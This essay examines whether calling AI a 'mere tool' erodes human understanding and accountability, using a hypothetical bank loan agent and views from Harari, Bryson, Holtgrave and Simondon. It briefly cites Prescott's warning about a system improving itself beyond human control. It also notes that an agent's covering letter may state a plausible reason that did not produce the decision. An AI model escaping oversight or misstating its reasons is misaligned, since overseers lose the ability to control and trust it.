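# Whether treating advanced AI as a mere tool undermines human understanding and responsibility

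## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a mere tool?

The tool view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the position that an AI system is an instrument of human purposes, and that only humans act and are responsible for what people do with it. Many people hold some version of this view without naming it. Managers ask which "AI tools" to buy, and companies that build very capable systems assure the public that humans remain in charge. Critics reply that the view does harm once AI does most of the work, because people stop following how the work gets done, lose any real part in it, and remain responsible in name only. The dispute concerns the tool view's effects on people; whether anyone could wrong an AI system is a separate question.

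In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI agent to process loan applications. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in software or in the world; the word implies neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. The agent reads each application, writes to the applicant for any missing papers, and drafts a decision with a covering letter. A loan officer looks over the draft and signs it. She signs 120 a day, which gives her four minutes for each file if she works eight hours without a break. One applicant, a roofer who earns most of his money in summer, gets a refusal. He phones the branch to ask why he was refused and who made the decision.

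The bank's easiest answer is that the officer made the decision with help from software. Whether that answer is adequate depends on what the bank means by calling the software a tool.

### A description, an attitude and a design

"Treating AI as a tool" can refer to a description of what the system is, an attitude toward the system while working with it, or engineers' design choice about what the system does by itself and what it leaves to the user. People often switch between these meanings.

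The think tank FreedomLab describes a tool as a passive extension of human agency, which people first make and then wield. This is roughly what people ordinarily mean when they use the word as a description. FreedomLab traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that natural things grow and move by principles of their own, whereas a table gets its form and purpose from a maker. On this view, the bank's refusal must have started with some person there, since purposes don't start in software.

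Citing Aristotle for this view is awkward, though, because he counted some people as tools. *Is AI a tool or are you?*, by the blogger Hilarius Bookbinder, quotes a passage of the *Politics* in which a helmsman has a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the look-out man. Aristotle also classed slaves as living tools. A look-out sees, judges and shouts, so something can serve another's purposes and still do a fair amount of the judging. That combination makes the loan agent hard to classify.

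Martin Heidegger wrote about this attitude, and he cared less about what tools are than about how people relate to them. On Hilarius Bookbinder's reading, someone who has mastered a tool stops noticing it. A touch typist thinks about words rather than the keyboard, while someone who has just bought a bandsaw watches the saw. In her first week, the loan officer probably reads the agent's drafts with that kind of attention. By the third month she may notice only the applicants, or only the signature box. This inattention is less obviously safe with the agent than with a keyboard, because the agent selects which figures she sees, whereas a keyboard just prints the letter she pressed.

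The kind of software doesn't determine people's attitude toward it, either. NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* describes a study of 403 professional writers in which treating generative AI as both a competitor and a partner was associated with the best long-term outcomes. The study doesn't show that this attitude caused the outcomes, but it does show that people can hold two attitudes toward the same technology at once, neither of which is treating it as a tool.

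The bank's design choices determine how independently the agent works. The bank could have it list an applicant's income and then wait for a question, or have it correspond with applicants overnight and deliver finished decisions in the morning. Even an agent designed to work independently can still be described as a tool. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours, and in the same paragraph calls them "the most powerful AI tool for work".

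The description, the attitude and the design can each be present without the other two. Suppose the tool view correctly describes the loan agent, which has no purposes of its own. The officer may still defer to it as she would to a senior colleague, and the bank may still let it run cases from start to finish. Slaveholders had the attitude alone, since they regarded people as instruments although those people were neither instruments nor designed to be. To see the design alone, suppose the bank restricts the agent so that it acts only when someone clicks, then introduces it in the staff newsletter as Robin, the new credit colleague. This is teammate framing, which means presenting an AI system as a colleague, employee or partner. The officer confides in Robin and trusts its advice. Robin is designed as a tool, but she doesn't regard it as one, and a philosopher who thinks the underlying model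 is an agent in some richer sense would also reject the description.

The word "mere" in "mere tool" adds the idea that nothing about the system deserves attention beyond its use. FreedomLab observes that companies with this attitude keep asking what they can do with AI and whether it did the job, and ignore everything else. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports a similar worry among organisation researchers, who think that seeing technology as a tool or a medium may hide material, symbolic and relational aspects of AI. These critics can accept that AI is useful, and even that it is a tool.

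Hilarius Bookbinder proposes a stricter standard, that a tool has to increase its user's agency. A rake makes clearing leaves faster, and the clearing is still recognisably the raker's own act. Morphine after surgery gives a patient more freedom, but Bookbinder thinks it stops being a tool once addiction takes that freedom away. By that standard, whether the loan agent is a tool depends on whether the refusals still look like something the officer did, and that can change after the bank buys it.

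### Harari's agent and Margaryan's tool

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, is the best-known opponent of describing AI as a tool. In an El País interview, Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he defined a tool as something in your hands that you fully control. The person holding a knife decides whether it goes into a salad or a person. An agent, in Harari's view, makes decisions itself, as an armed drone would if it could choose which building to hit. He had called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" at Davos that January, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

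Full control is a demanding test of whether something is a tool, since a chainsaw can kick back and nobody calls it an agent. The more important part of Harari's definition concerns decisions. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, reports that he told *The Economist* that humans still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. That is much closer to the position of the loan officer signing her 120 files.

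Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks Harari has the matter backwards. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes an earlier version of his claim, calls it erroneous, and sorts public talk about AI into three framings:

- **Competitor.** AI is a rival that will displace people. Margaryan puts Harari here. Agency passes from people to machines in this story, or more accurately, she says, to whoever designs and controls the machines.
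- **Collaborator.** AI is a partner, and humans and machines both have agency. She objects that collaboration takes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and comparable moral responsibility.
- **Tool.** The human is at the helm and uses AI to reach goals of her own. Margaryan defends this framing, on the ground that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that current machines can't.

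All three views of an AI system could appear in one bank. The officer who expects to lose her job sees it as a competitor, the newsletter that welcomes Robin presents it as a collaborator, and the manager who tells the roofer that the officer made the decision treats it as a tool.

Harari and Margaryan disagree less than their slogans suggest. The loan agent selects refusal over approval, so it passes Harari's test for an agent. It presumably doesn't worry about whether it was fair to roofers, so it fails Margaryan's. Both can be right about the same software, but they draw different conclusions. Harari infers that people are losing control, while Margaryan infers that people should keep it.

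Margaryan's tool framing also combines the three meanings of "tool". The claim that machines lack agency is a description, the view that the person belongs at the centre is an attitude, and the requirement that AI "should remain firmly under human control" is a demand on design. A bank could agree with all three and still run the overnight version of the agent. Margaryan sees some of the danger, and warns that people who accept AI as a tool may come to depend on it and on the logic it encodes.

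The newest figures on how much agents do unaided come from OpenAI and cover research work inside the company. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, all without human intervention. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs and serves models. These are the company's own estimates, and work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

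Outside testers find a similar unevenness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports that models are still improving fast on work that a computer can check, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that in real work inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks models complete unaided are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. The loan agent's job includes both kinds of work. Anyone can check whether a payslip is missing, but predicting whether a roofer will keep up his payments for five years takes judgment, and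 the bank is slow to find out whether the prediction was right.

### What the officer can know

The roofer's "why" could be a request for quite different amounts of knowledge.

The most modest kind of understanding is knowing what a system is good for. The officer may have learned that the agent almost never overlooks a missing signature and often goes wrong on seasonal pay. This is practical knowledge, gained from use, of what the agent will do and how to get the result she wants, without knowing its inner workings. A more demanding kind is knowing the reasons for one output. Suppose the agent averaged the roofer's income over the last three months, December to February, and the average fell below the bank's threshold. The roofer called the bank to hear that explanation. Knowing the mechanism is more demanding still, in a different direction. It requires understanding how the model turns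 the text of an application into a draft, well enough to predict what it would do with an unfamiliar file.

A person can have one of these without the others. An engineer can know how her company trained the model and have no idea why it refused the roofer. The officer might find the three winter months in a log without knowing what a neural network is. Staff can have excellent practical knowledge of a system that is opaque, meaning that people see its outputs but can't follow how it reached them. The covering letter can also mislead, because the agent writes it and may give a plausible reason that isn't the one that produced the refusal.

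Harari's larger fear is that people could lose understanding at every level. Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports his warning that AI could invent and manage financial devices that people can't understand. In the interview that Antena 3 relays, he compares this to the situation of cows and hens, whose lives the human financial system governs although they have no idea that finance exists. The loan officer, by contrast, knows what a loan is, what the agent is for and roughly where it fails. But she may not know the reason for this refusal, which is the one thing the roofer asked her for.

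### Who answers for the refusal

His other question, who decided, conflates several kinds of responsibility. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons because of what one did. Accountability is a duty, set by a role or an institution, to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or face punishment, and it can exist without moral fault.

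Suppose that averaging the winter months was simply a mistake. If the officer had four minutes and no way to see which months the agent had used, blaming her seems unfair. If she had noticed the pattern in spring and gone on signing, it seems fair enough. Her accountability is the same in both cases, because her signature makes her the person who must explain. The bank, depending on the law, might owe the roofer compensation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. The agent itself owes him nothing. Harari told El País, as Infobae reports, that an AI can't hold a bank account because it has no legal personality, and something without legal personality can't pay damages either. (He also pointed to a decision by Argentina's government to allow companies run by non-human entities, so this may not hold everywhere for good.)

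These terms let us define "responsibility in name" fairly exactly as accountability or liability that falls on someone who lacks the knowledge and control that would make blame fitting. This isn't always unjust. A government minister answers for files she has never opened, and most people think this is sensible, partly because she has the power to change how her department works, which the loan officer does not. Some philosophers go further and argue that for certain harms nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

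### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The objection to the tool view combines two claims. The first is that people who regard a system as a mere tool end up understanding it, or their own work, less than they otherwise would. The second is that the tool view leaves people responsible for outcomes they could neither understand nor influence, and may excuse others who could. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an officer might understand the agent thoroughly but have no authority to overrule it, and a bank's directors might pay every claim in full without understanding the agent at all.

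The cleanest test of the claim about understanding would be to give two groups of officers the same agent, describe it to one group as a tool and to the other as something else, and compare how well each group can predict its behavior, explain it and catch its errors. Studies of people who lose skills while using AI are less direct evidence, because they measure the effects of use. They count against the tool view only if a different attitude or design would have preserved the skill. If even engineers with the best instruments available can't recover the reasons for an output, then the officer's attitude isn't to blame for her not knowing them, and changing it wouldn't help.

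To assess the claim about responsibility, we need to know whom people blame when the label on the system changes, and whom courts and employers have held responsible. We also need details of the job. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and the bank would no doubt say the same about loans. Testing that assurance means finding out how many minutes the officer gets per draft, whether she can see the agent's reasons, whether she may refuse to sign, and what happens to her daily count when she does. The number of drafts she overturns is weak evidence by itself, since the drafts may be good. Adding some bad drafts and counting how many she signs would be a better test.

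## What speaks for calling AI a tool?

Defenders of the tool view usually care about its consequences at least as much as its accuracy. They fear that if the bank is allowed to say its loan agent decided, the roofer's complaint will end with a piece of software, and the people who bought the software will never have to deal with it. Their four main arguments concern blame, collaboration, practical knowledge and purposes. The arguments are independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

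### Blaming the machine

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave the argument about blame its best-known form. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) defines a robot as anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, which includes a program that listens and talks, as well as the loan agent. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She has since said in Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that she regrets the title, because the history of slavery makes people hear "humans you own". Some readers concluded that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway.

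Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People design, make, own and operate robots, and they determine what robots aim at, if only by choosing how the robots will learn.
2. The people who determine a thing's aims and put it to work are responsible for what it does.
3. If institutions talk as though the robot made the decision, blame will go to the robot, which can't answer for anything, and the responsible people will escape it.
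4. Institutions should therefore present robots as tools, in public and in law, and look for fault in the operator, the manufacturer or whoever gave the orders.

Bryson's argument does not depend on whether the robot has a mind. Many people would defend the same conclusion by listing capacities that AI lacks, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, comes closer to this approach. When her cat needed two serious operations, a chatbot asked her to come back the next day with news, but she told IBM that "of course it doesn't care about my cat". She also thinks that moral questions call for lived experience, which no training set contains, and she holds that "the only accountable entity is the human being". Her reasons could weaken as AI systems change. Bryson's are more durable, since a much cleverer loan agent would still be something that people built, bought and switched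 on.

Bryson's clearest example, an unstaffed railway station, involves hardly any AI. The station works well most of the time, and its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station could otherwise offer. But when the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary and lowered what passengers can expect of it, from what a reasonable employee could do to what a machine can do. The bank gains in the same way if its staff may tell the roofer that "the system" turned him down. According to *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the phrase "killer robots" has a similar effect, because it encourages the public to think of robots as sentient competitors, and that belief protects the people and organisations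 who use them.

The weak point is the claim that people will blame the robot. Bryson compares this to blaming privates, as a few "bad apples", for American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. She thinks ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. But the privates were full agents, and admitting this doesn't excuse their commanders. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same thing, so calling something an agent doesn't by itself make anyone else less responsible. Bryson herself calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor".

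The remaining argument for calling AI a tool is that people who hear "the agent decided" will stop looking for a responsible person. This psychological prediction may well be right, but it needs to be tested with experiments on labels, because no definition of agency can settle it.

Her argument also doesn't settle which person is responsible. She writes that damage from a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, unless poor manufacturing caused it. If the loan officer counts as the operator, she is responsible under this rule for the refusal of the roofer's loan. The comparison with Abu Ghraib suggests instead that the managers who gave her four minutes per file are responsible. Both answers are consistent with calling the agent a tool, and the bank will probably prefer to hold the loan officer responsible.

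Bryson thinks the people who build robots should give owners access to the program-level interface as well as the more sociable one, so that owners form an accurate picture of what they are dealing with. The loan officer sees only finished drafts and covering letters. By Bryson's standard, the bank has called the agent a tool without giving the officer the access that should come with one.

### Working with something that isn't a colleague

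The second argument, against calling AI a teammate, depends on what collaboration is. Margaryan quotes unnamed critics who object that "collaboration requires agents of similar status". The wording apparently comes from Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023). *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* refers to collaborators who "are (or behave as if they are) of similar status", and presents this as an assumption at the heart of the concept. Margaryan's version drops the parenthesis and turns the assumption into a requirement. The difference matters for a system like Robin, the newsletter's name for the loan agent. Robin might meet the original condition by behaving convincingly enough like a peer, but behaviour alone would not meet Margaryan's.

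The argument's first premise is the assumption about similar status, and its second is that current AI systems don't satisfy that assumption. Robbins and colleagues conclude that "collaboration" misdescribes what people do with these systems. They argue instead that a machine stands in a relation of heteronomy to human beings, which means that its purposes come from outside it. The machine may be quite independent in choosing means, but at least one human always chooses the ends, and that human's interests may differ from the user's.

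This last point is the most valuable part of the argument, and it depends little on how collaboration is defined. Robbins and colleagues describe workplace AI as primarily "an extension of capital, not of labor", because the employer will usually own the supposed co-worker. Suppose the officer tells Robin that she can't keep up with 120 files a day. A human colleague might keep that to himself, but Robin belongs to the bank, and software agents may pass on what they learn through shared databases, as Bryson noted in 2010. Robin may be a tool, but it isn't the officer's, and its friendly name led her to misjudge her situation.

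One can also describe the relationship accurately without deciding whether the machine is an agent. *Instrumental Robots* considers a passenger in a self-driving car who would take over if necessary. On a natural reading, the car intends to drive to a certain address, and the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that they drive home together, as joint action would require. Similarly, the officer uses the loan agent to get through her files. On this account, the machine may have something like intentions, but it still isn't a partner.

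Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Cambridge and University College London, objects to talk of collaboration for a different reason. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), he points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer or pianist-piano collaboration, but his main complaint is about credit. With ordinary software, programmers get paid and credited for the program, and users for what they make with it. AI also depends on people who label training data, often in poor countries and for low pay. ChatGPT's toxicity filters relied on Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour, according to a *Time* investigation that Sarkar cites. Crediting the computer as a collaborator hides these people's contribution. Sarkar thinks that "human-AI collaboration" is really collaboration among humans, most of whom never meet.

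Sarkar is right that the phrase hides them, but "tool" hides them too. He describes the tool model as a relation between two parties, the toolmaker and the user, and says that AI adds a third. Someone who thinks of the loan agent as a hammer has no more reason to ask who labelled its training data than someone who thinks of it as Robin. Sarkar's evidence supports telling people where a system's abilities came from, whatever they call it.

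The main objection to the whole argument is that teammates needn't be alike. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) reviews the dispute among engineers and reports that critics accuse Sarkar and Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose design framework combines high automation with high human control, of confusing "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A search-and-rescue dog and its handler are a team. The dog can do things the handler can't, and the handler probably couldn't explain how it tells scents apart. But nobody thinks they have comparable moral responsibility, and if the dog bites a bystander, the handler has to answer for it.

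The dog example refutes the argument as a claim about what words mean. It doesn't affect the point about ownership, since a handler knows whom the dog works for. It also weakens the link between the first two arguments, because people call the dog a teammate without holding it liable for damage.

A word for what the officer and the agent do together would also be useful in practice. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that separate actions that are ethically correct can combine into a wrong outcome. Suppose the bank's rules require the last three months of income. The agent averages the three months correctly, the officer correctly confirms that the draft follows the rules, and the bank still unfairly refuses a roofer who earns his money in summer. An investigator who checks the tool and its user separately will find nothing wrong with either. She has to look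 at how their actions combine, and especially at whether it was anyone's job to notice seasonal work.

Sarkar's comparison also depends on when he made it. He asks whether AI behaves like a human collaborator in all important respects, answers "almost certainly 'no'" for now, and expects that to change as training methods improve. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, had already warned against relying too much on the current state of machines. He criticised a set of British principles for robotics for moving from the claim that robots are tools to the claim that they are "just tools". He agreed that most robots at the time were little more than tools, but did not think this limited what later robots could be.

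Prescott's distinction between what robots are and how people see them reveals a possibility that defenders of the tool view tend to overlook. Machines might acquire significant psychological capacities while people still see them as tools. He mentions the danger that people convinced AI is only a tool may fail to recognise the early signs of a system improving itself beyond human control. People would then understand AI less well because the tool view had once been accurate.

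### The robot-painter and the toaster

David Holtgrave, a philosopher at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, doesn't deny that AI can count as an agent of some kind. He asks what anyone gains by describing it that way. The argument of Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), has this structure:

1. When a person and a device produce something, we should call the device an agent only if that explains the result better than the person's agency does alone.
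2. The device's agency seems to add something only when the result differs from what the person intended.
3. A person with enough practical knowledge of the device can explain such differences by her own handling of it, or by chance.
4. So people need to see agency in the device only while they lack practical knowledge of it.

His simplest case is a painter making toast. We can equally say that the toaster toasted the bread or that the painter did, and the second description leaves nothing out. If someone burns his hair trying to dry it with the toaster, his not knowing what toasters are for explains the burn better than the toaster's wishes do.

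The painter then buys a robot that paints on command. It draws a single line exactly as she wants, but when she asks for a whole picture, it often fails badly or produces something she didn't expect. She learns to give longer and more precise instructions, until she knows how to get what she wants and what she can reasonably ask for. A visitor who sees only the robot's moving arm later complains in the gallery that a robot made the picture. The painter disagrees, because to her the robot is another way of putting paint on canvas. Holtgrave thinks the visitor would have to agree with her if he knew what she knows, and would then attribute any flaw in the picture to her mistake in using the robot.

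Holtgrave thinks it doesn't matter that modern AI is opaque. A photographer who knows very little about the physics inside a camera can still learn what it will and won't do by taking a lot of pictures. It also doesn't matter much that AI gives different outputs for the same input. People who throw dice intend to get a random result, and no second agent has to be involved. Practical knowledge of an AI system may include knowing how much its outputs vary.

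The tool view describes cameras well, and much ordinary use of chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for a song in the style of Nick Cave and gets a bad one has often just written a bad prompt. The view also helps correct our habit of reading intentions into anything that surprises us.

Holtgrave's argument runs into difficulty when the device is a person. He considers a labourer on a building site, who may be both an agent and a tool of the firm. He replies that if the building fails, it would be implausible to explain the failure by the managers' lack of practical knowledge about the labourer. But sometimes that is a good explanation, for instance when a foreman gives an apprentice work that he should have known was too hard. Conversely, a foreman who has worked with the same bricklayer for twenty years may predict him better than most people predict their printers, and the bricklayer is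 still an agent. Holtgrave's argument therefore works only for things whose claim to agency was already weak, and he assumes that AI is one of them.

A system that acts for hours and meets situations its user never saw is a harder test of the tool view. OpenAI reports that agents already finish some four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Suppose the loan agent, working overnight, writes to a florist to ask for her missing accounts. She replies that her business partner has died, that his executor has the accounts, and that she can send bank statements instead. Nobody at the bank has told the agent what to do in this situation. It accepts the statements, treats the dead partner's half of the takings as income that has stopped, and drafts a refusal.

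Holtgrave compares the output with what the user intended and explains any difference by how the user handled the tool. But the officer had no intention concerning dead business partners, so there is nothing to compare the output with. The comparison with dice also fails, because someone who throws a die knows the six possible results and accepts in advance whichever comes up, whereas the officer couldn't have listed the things that might happen overnight. Nor can she learn as the painter did, by giving an order, looking at the canvas and giving a better order, because she sees a finished draft after a hundred steps. If she signs a refusal, she'll also never find out whether the florist would have repaid the loan.

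Holtgrave could answer that practical knowledge includes knowing when not to use a device. After seeing enough strange files, the officer might learn that the agent handles bereavement cases badly and take them over herself. That's true, and good managers treat their staff the same way. But she has to notice the strange files first, and she needs the time and authority to take the cases back.

He admits that the knowledge his argument requires may be out of reach for now. He calls the hope of explaining how these systems work internally "rather speculative", but adds that the opposite view is no less speculative. He nevertheless suggests in a footnote that much of his argument extends to artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence, because it concerns when people should attribute agency, not what agency is. The argument looks least convincing in this extension, because the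 more situations a system can handle by itself, the more a user has to know before she can treat all its surprises as her own mistakes.

Holtgrave has shown only that a system can be a mere tool for people who know it well enough. On this account, the loan agent might be a tool for an engineer who has tested it for a year, but not for the officer, who was merely given it. Similarly, it's fair to attribute flaws in the painting to a painter who chose her robot, practised with it and kept working until she was satisfied. The officer did none of that, and the florist's refusal doesn't become her mistake just because a more knowledgeable user would have prevented it.

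### Whose purposes?

Ober and Tasioulas (2024) make a humanist argument in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, proposing Aristotle's ethics as the best framework for thinking about AI. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*, they want to root AI ethics in human flourishing, which centres on exercising distinctively human capabilities. In this view, AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that enable people and communities to flourish, and do not have a moral standing comparable to ours.

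The argument for calling AI a tool starts from the premise that ends worth pursuing belong to the lives of persons. An AI system has no such life, so its worth depends on what it does for people. People should therefore set the ends and use AI as a means. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev held a similar view in 1933, before AI existed. Margaryan quotes his remark that "there can be no technological goals in life".

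Pope Leo XIV gave the idea that AI is a tool its widest audience. His *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025), addressed to a meeting in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance, repeats his predecessor Francis's words that AI is "above all else a tool". He added that tools "point to the human intelligence that crafted them" and take much of their ethical force from the intentions of those who use them (Catholic World Report, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, 2025). That same month, he told politicians in Rome not to forget that AI is a tool, and that "our personal life has greater value than any algorithm" (Shelton, *Pope Leo warns leaders about pitfalls of AI*, 2025).

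These arguments require more of AI than the bank's answer to the roofer suggests. If flourishing consists in *exercising* human capabilities, good results aren't enough. An AI agent that made excellent lending decisions but left the loan officer with nothing to do but sign would serve the borrowers but fail the officer, because she would no longer be exercising her capabilities. It would also fail Bookbinder's standard that a tool must increase its user's agency. So AI becomes an "intelligent tool" only if engineers and employers make it one, whatever they call it.

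Christopher Reilly, a Catholic writer on bioethics and technology, accepts the Pope's description of AI as a tool but thinks it incomplete. *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* (Reilly, 2026) lists several advantages of the word "tool". The word counters exaggerated claims that AI rivals human beings, reminds people that moral responsibility is theirs, and directs attention to ordinary work. It can even prompt criticism of AI, since anyone who thinks of AI as a device for efficiency may wonder whether workers will lose interest in their jobs or lose the skills they need.

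Reilly worries that people also associate tools with moral neutrality. We rarely ask whether a hammer or a vacuum cleaner is good or bad, because that depends on the person using it. By calling AI a tool, corporate leaders and engineers can make systems that reshape a society seem just as neutral. Reilly's example is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's popular saying that AI is "a tool, not a threat", which overlooks that something can be both.

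Bryson fears that calling AI an agent will let makers and owners blame the machine, but Reilly has found that they can also shift blame to the user by calling it a neutral tool. The software company tells the bank that it only supplies a tool, and the bank tells the roofer that the officer made the decision. Each passes on the blame while still saying that humans are responsible.

Reilly objects to the slogan most people hear, not to what Leo XIV actually said. The slogan leaves out the qualifications that Leo and Bryson make. Leo calls AI a tool "above all else," which leaves room for it to be other things as well. He says a tool takes *much* of its ethical force from its users, so the rest may come from elsewhere, and he mentions the makers before the users. Bryson also holds manufacturers responsible.

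Careful wording doesn't solve everything, though. The humanist argument assumes that people can keep the ends and leave the means to the machine, which is harder than it sounds. The bank's end is to lend to people who will repay, but somebody or something has to decide what counts as evidence that a person will repay. In the roofer's case, the agent chose his income from December to February. That choice of means also determined what the bank's purpose amounted to for anyone who works outdoors. If an agent makes thousands of such choices, the directors may still be able to state the bank's purpose accurately and have very little idea what the bank is doing.

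Early enthusiasts for working with computers saw part of this difficulty. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider imagined that people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. According to Margaryan, he conceded that the people who remained involved might end up serving the machines more than the machines served them.

### Having to answer and being able to

Together, the arguments make a good case that the roofer should be able to find a person who owes him an answer. People built the agent and chose what the bank wanted from it, and its speed and fluency don't cancel their obligations. The objections don't defeat this conclusion, which would hold even if everyone agreed to call the system an agent.

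That person may lack the expertise to give him the answer. When a chatbot suggests references for a paper, Rossi opens every one to check that it exists and supports the claim, which she can do because she has worked in the field for more than three decades. She is much less comfortable with "vibe coding", in which people create software by describing it in ordinary language. She says a trained developer can read the result and catch the errors, while a person with no grounding in code can't evaluate it and won't notice a security hole.

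Rossi's rule makes both of them accountable for the software, but only the developer can do the checking that makes the rule reasonable. The loan officer is somewhere in between. She knows lending as well as the developer knows code, and with the right information she could have told the roofer what went wrong. But she has four minutes, and the draft doesn't show which months the agent averaged.

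## Can seeing a machine only by its use prevent people from understanding it?

Some philosophers of technology think that people who care about a machine only for what it delivers will design machines, buy them and teach about them in ways that leave nearly everyone ignorant of how they work. If they are right, the missing months on the loan officer's screen, which look like a design fault that a programmer could fix in an afternoon, are one effect of the tool view.

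### Slaves and rebels

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that seeing a machine only by its use can prevent people from understanding it. He thought educated people found meaning in paintings but only usefulness in machines. The book's introduction, part of which Monoskop's *Gilbert Simondon* reproduces in English, describes culture as "a system of defense designed to safeguard man from technics", a term that covers tools, machines and the skills that go with them. He attributed the supposed opposition between man and machine to "mere ignorance or resentment".

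*Notes on Gilbert Simondon's "On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects"* (Perone, 2025) explains that such a culture holds two contradictory ideas about machines. It sees a machine as mere matter with a use, but also as a robot with hostile intentions that might rise against us at any time. Simondon adds that people try to hold both ideas by insisting that machines stay in man's service, as though enslaving them would prevent a revolt.

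The same ignorance could plausibly produce both. Someone who knows only what a machine normally does can't explain it when the machine does something else, and he has learned from films to suspect that it has a will of its own. But Simondon is too quick to attribute fear to ignorance, since it was a roboticist, Prescott, who warned that people might miss the early signs of a system improving itself beyond human control.

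Simondon's own description falls between the two ideas. In an extract that Alombert (2024), in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*, collects, he calls the technical object more than a tool and less than a slave. A slave can revolt, which means taking up new ends. A machine can break down, and the breakdown may look like madness, but it can only adapt its behaviour to ends that somebody gave it. He also claims that an automaton never changes its own structure in response to what it takes in. That was a fair description of the calculating machines of the 1950s, but it has aged badly, since training a neural network consists of changing its internal numbers in response to data. (Once a company puts the network to work, those numbers usually stay fixed.)

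Simondon calls people's estrangement from machines alienation, using Marx's term more broadly. For Marx, the factory worker is alienated because he doesn't own the loom. Simondon agrees that ownership matters, but he thinks the owner is alienated too, because neither of them has a working relationship with the loom. An eighteenth-century craftsman who got a better tool felt the improvement in his own hands, while a nineteenth-century worker beside an automatic loom watched the results. The bank's directors are in much the same position as the loan officer. They see how many files the agent closed and she sees the drafts, but nobody has watched it deal with a roofer.

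### The turbine in the pipe

One of Simondon's examples of what people miss when they see a machine only by its use is the Guimbal turbine, which has its generator inside the water pipe of a dam. In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon explains that the water driving the turbine also carries away the generator's heat. The generator looks absurd at first sight because it is so small that the heat from its own current ought to destroy it. It sits in a casing full of oil, which insulates it, passes its heat to the water, lubricates the moving parts and keeps the water out. The generator has to be that small to fit in the pipe, and it can be that small only because it is under water.

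Someone who knows the turbine only as "the thing that makes electricity" has an accurate description that is enough for most purposes. But he couldn't explain why it would burn out in the open air, and he might well suggest moving it somewhere easier to reach. Simondon concludes that you have to study a machine while it is running, in the surroundings it depends on.

The loan agent's performance also depends on its surroundings. Averaging the last three months of income works well for applicants with salaries. In a town full of roofers, the same method misjudges people who apply in March, because it counts only the slow winter months. Nothing inside the agent has changed, and a manager who knows it only as "the thing that decides loans", with an accuracy of, say, 96%, has no reason to expect the errors.

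Simondon contrasts open machines with closed ones. People can inspect, adjust, repair and extend an open machine. Ideally, it combines parts that last almost forever with parts that anyone can replace, such as a fuse. A closed machine comes as a single block, so its owner can only accept or reject it as a whole. Simondon illustrates the difference with airliners that broke up in flight. (He says Boeings, but was probably thinking of the British Comet.) He says it was a gross mistake to call them bad planes, and much better to find out where the metal had fatigued.

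Simondon also denied that full automation is the height of technical progress. Making a machine run by itself in one fixed way rules out many other things it could have done. A better machine has what he called a margin of indeterminacy, which lets it respond to outside information, and it needs a person to coordinate it with other machines. Simondon compares this person to an orchestra conductor, who works among the players and must know more about them than how loudly they play.

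AI agents fit this scheme awkwardly. They are open in that they respond to outside information far better than any machine Simondon knew, but they are also very hard to take apart. The officer can't remove the part of a neural network that deals with winter income the way she could replace a fuse.

Simondon wanted a technical culture that would make people capable of living with open machines. He meant shared knowledge of how machines work, which would let people apply what they learn about one machine to another. He thought children should know what self-regulation is the way they know theorems. Someone who understands how a thermostat corrects itself already partly understands the governor on a steam engine.

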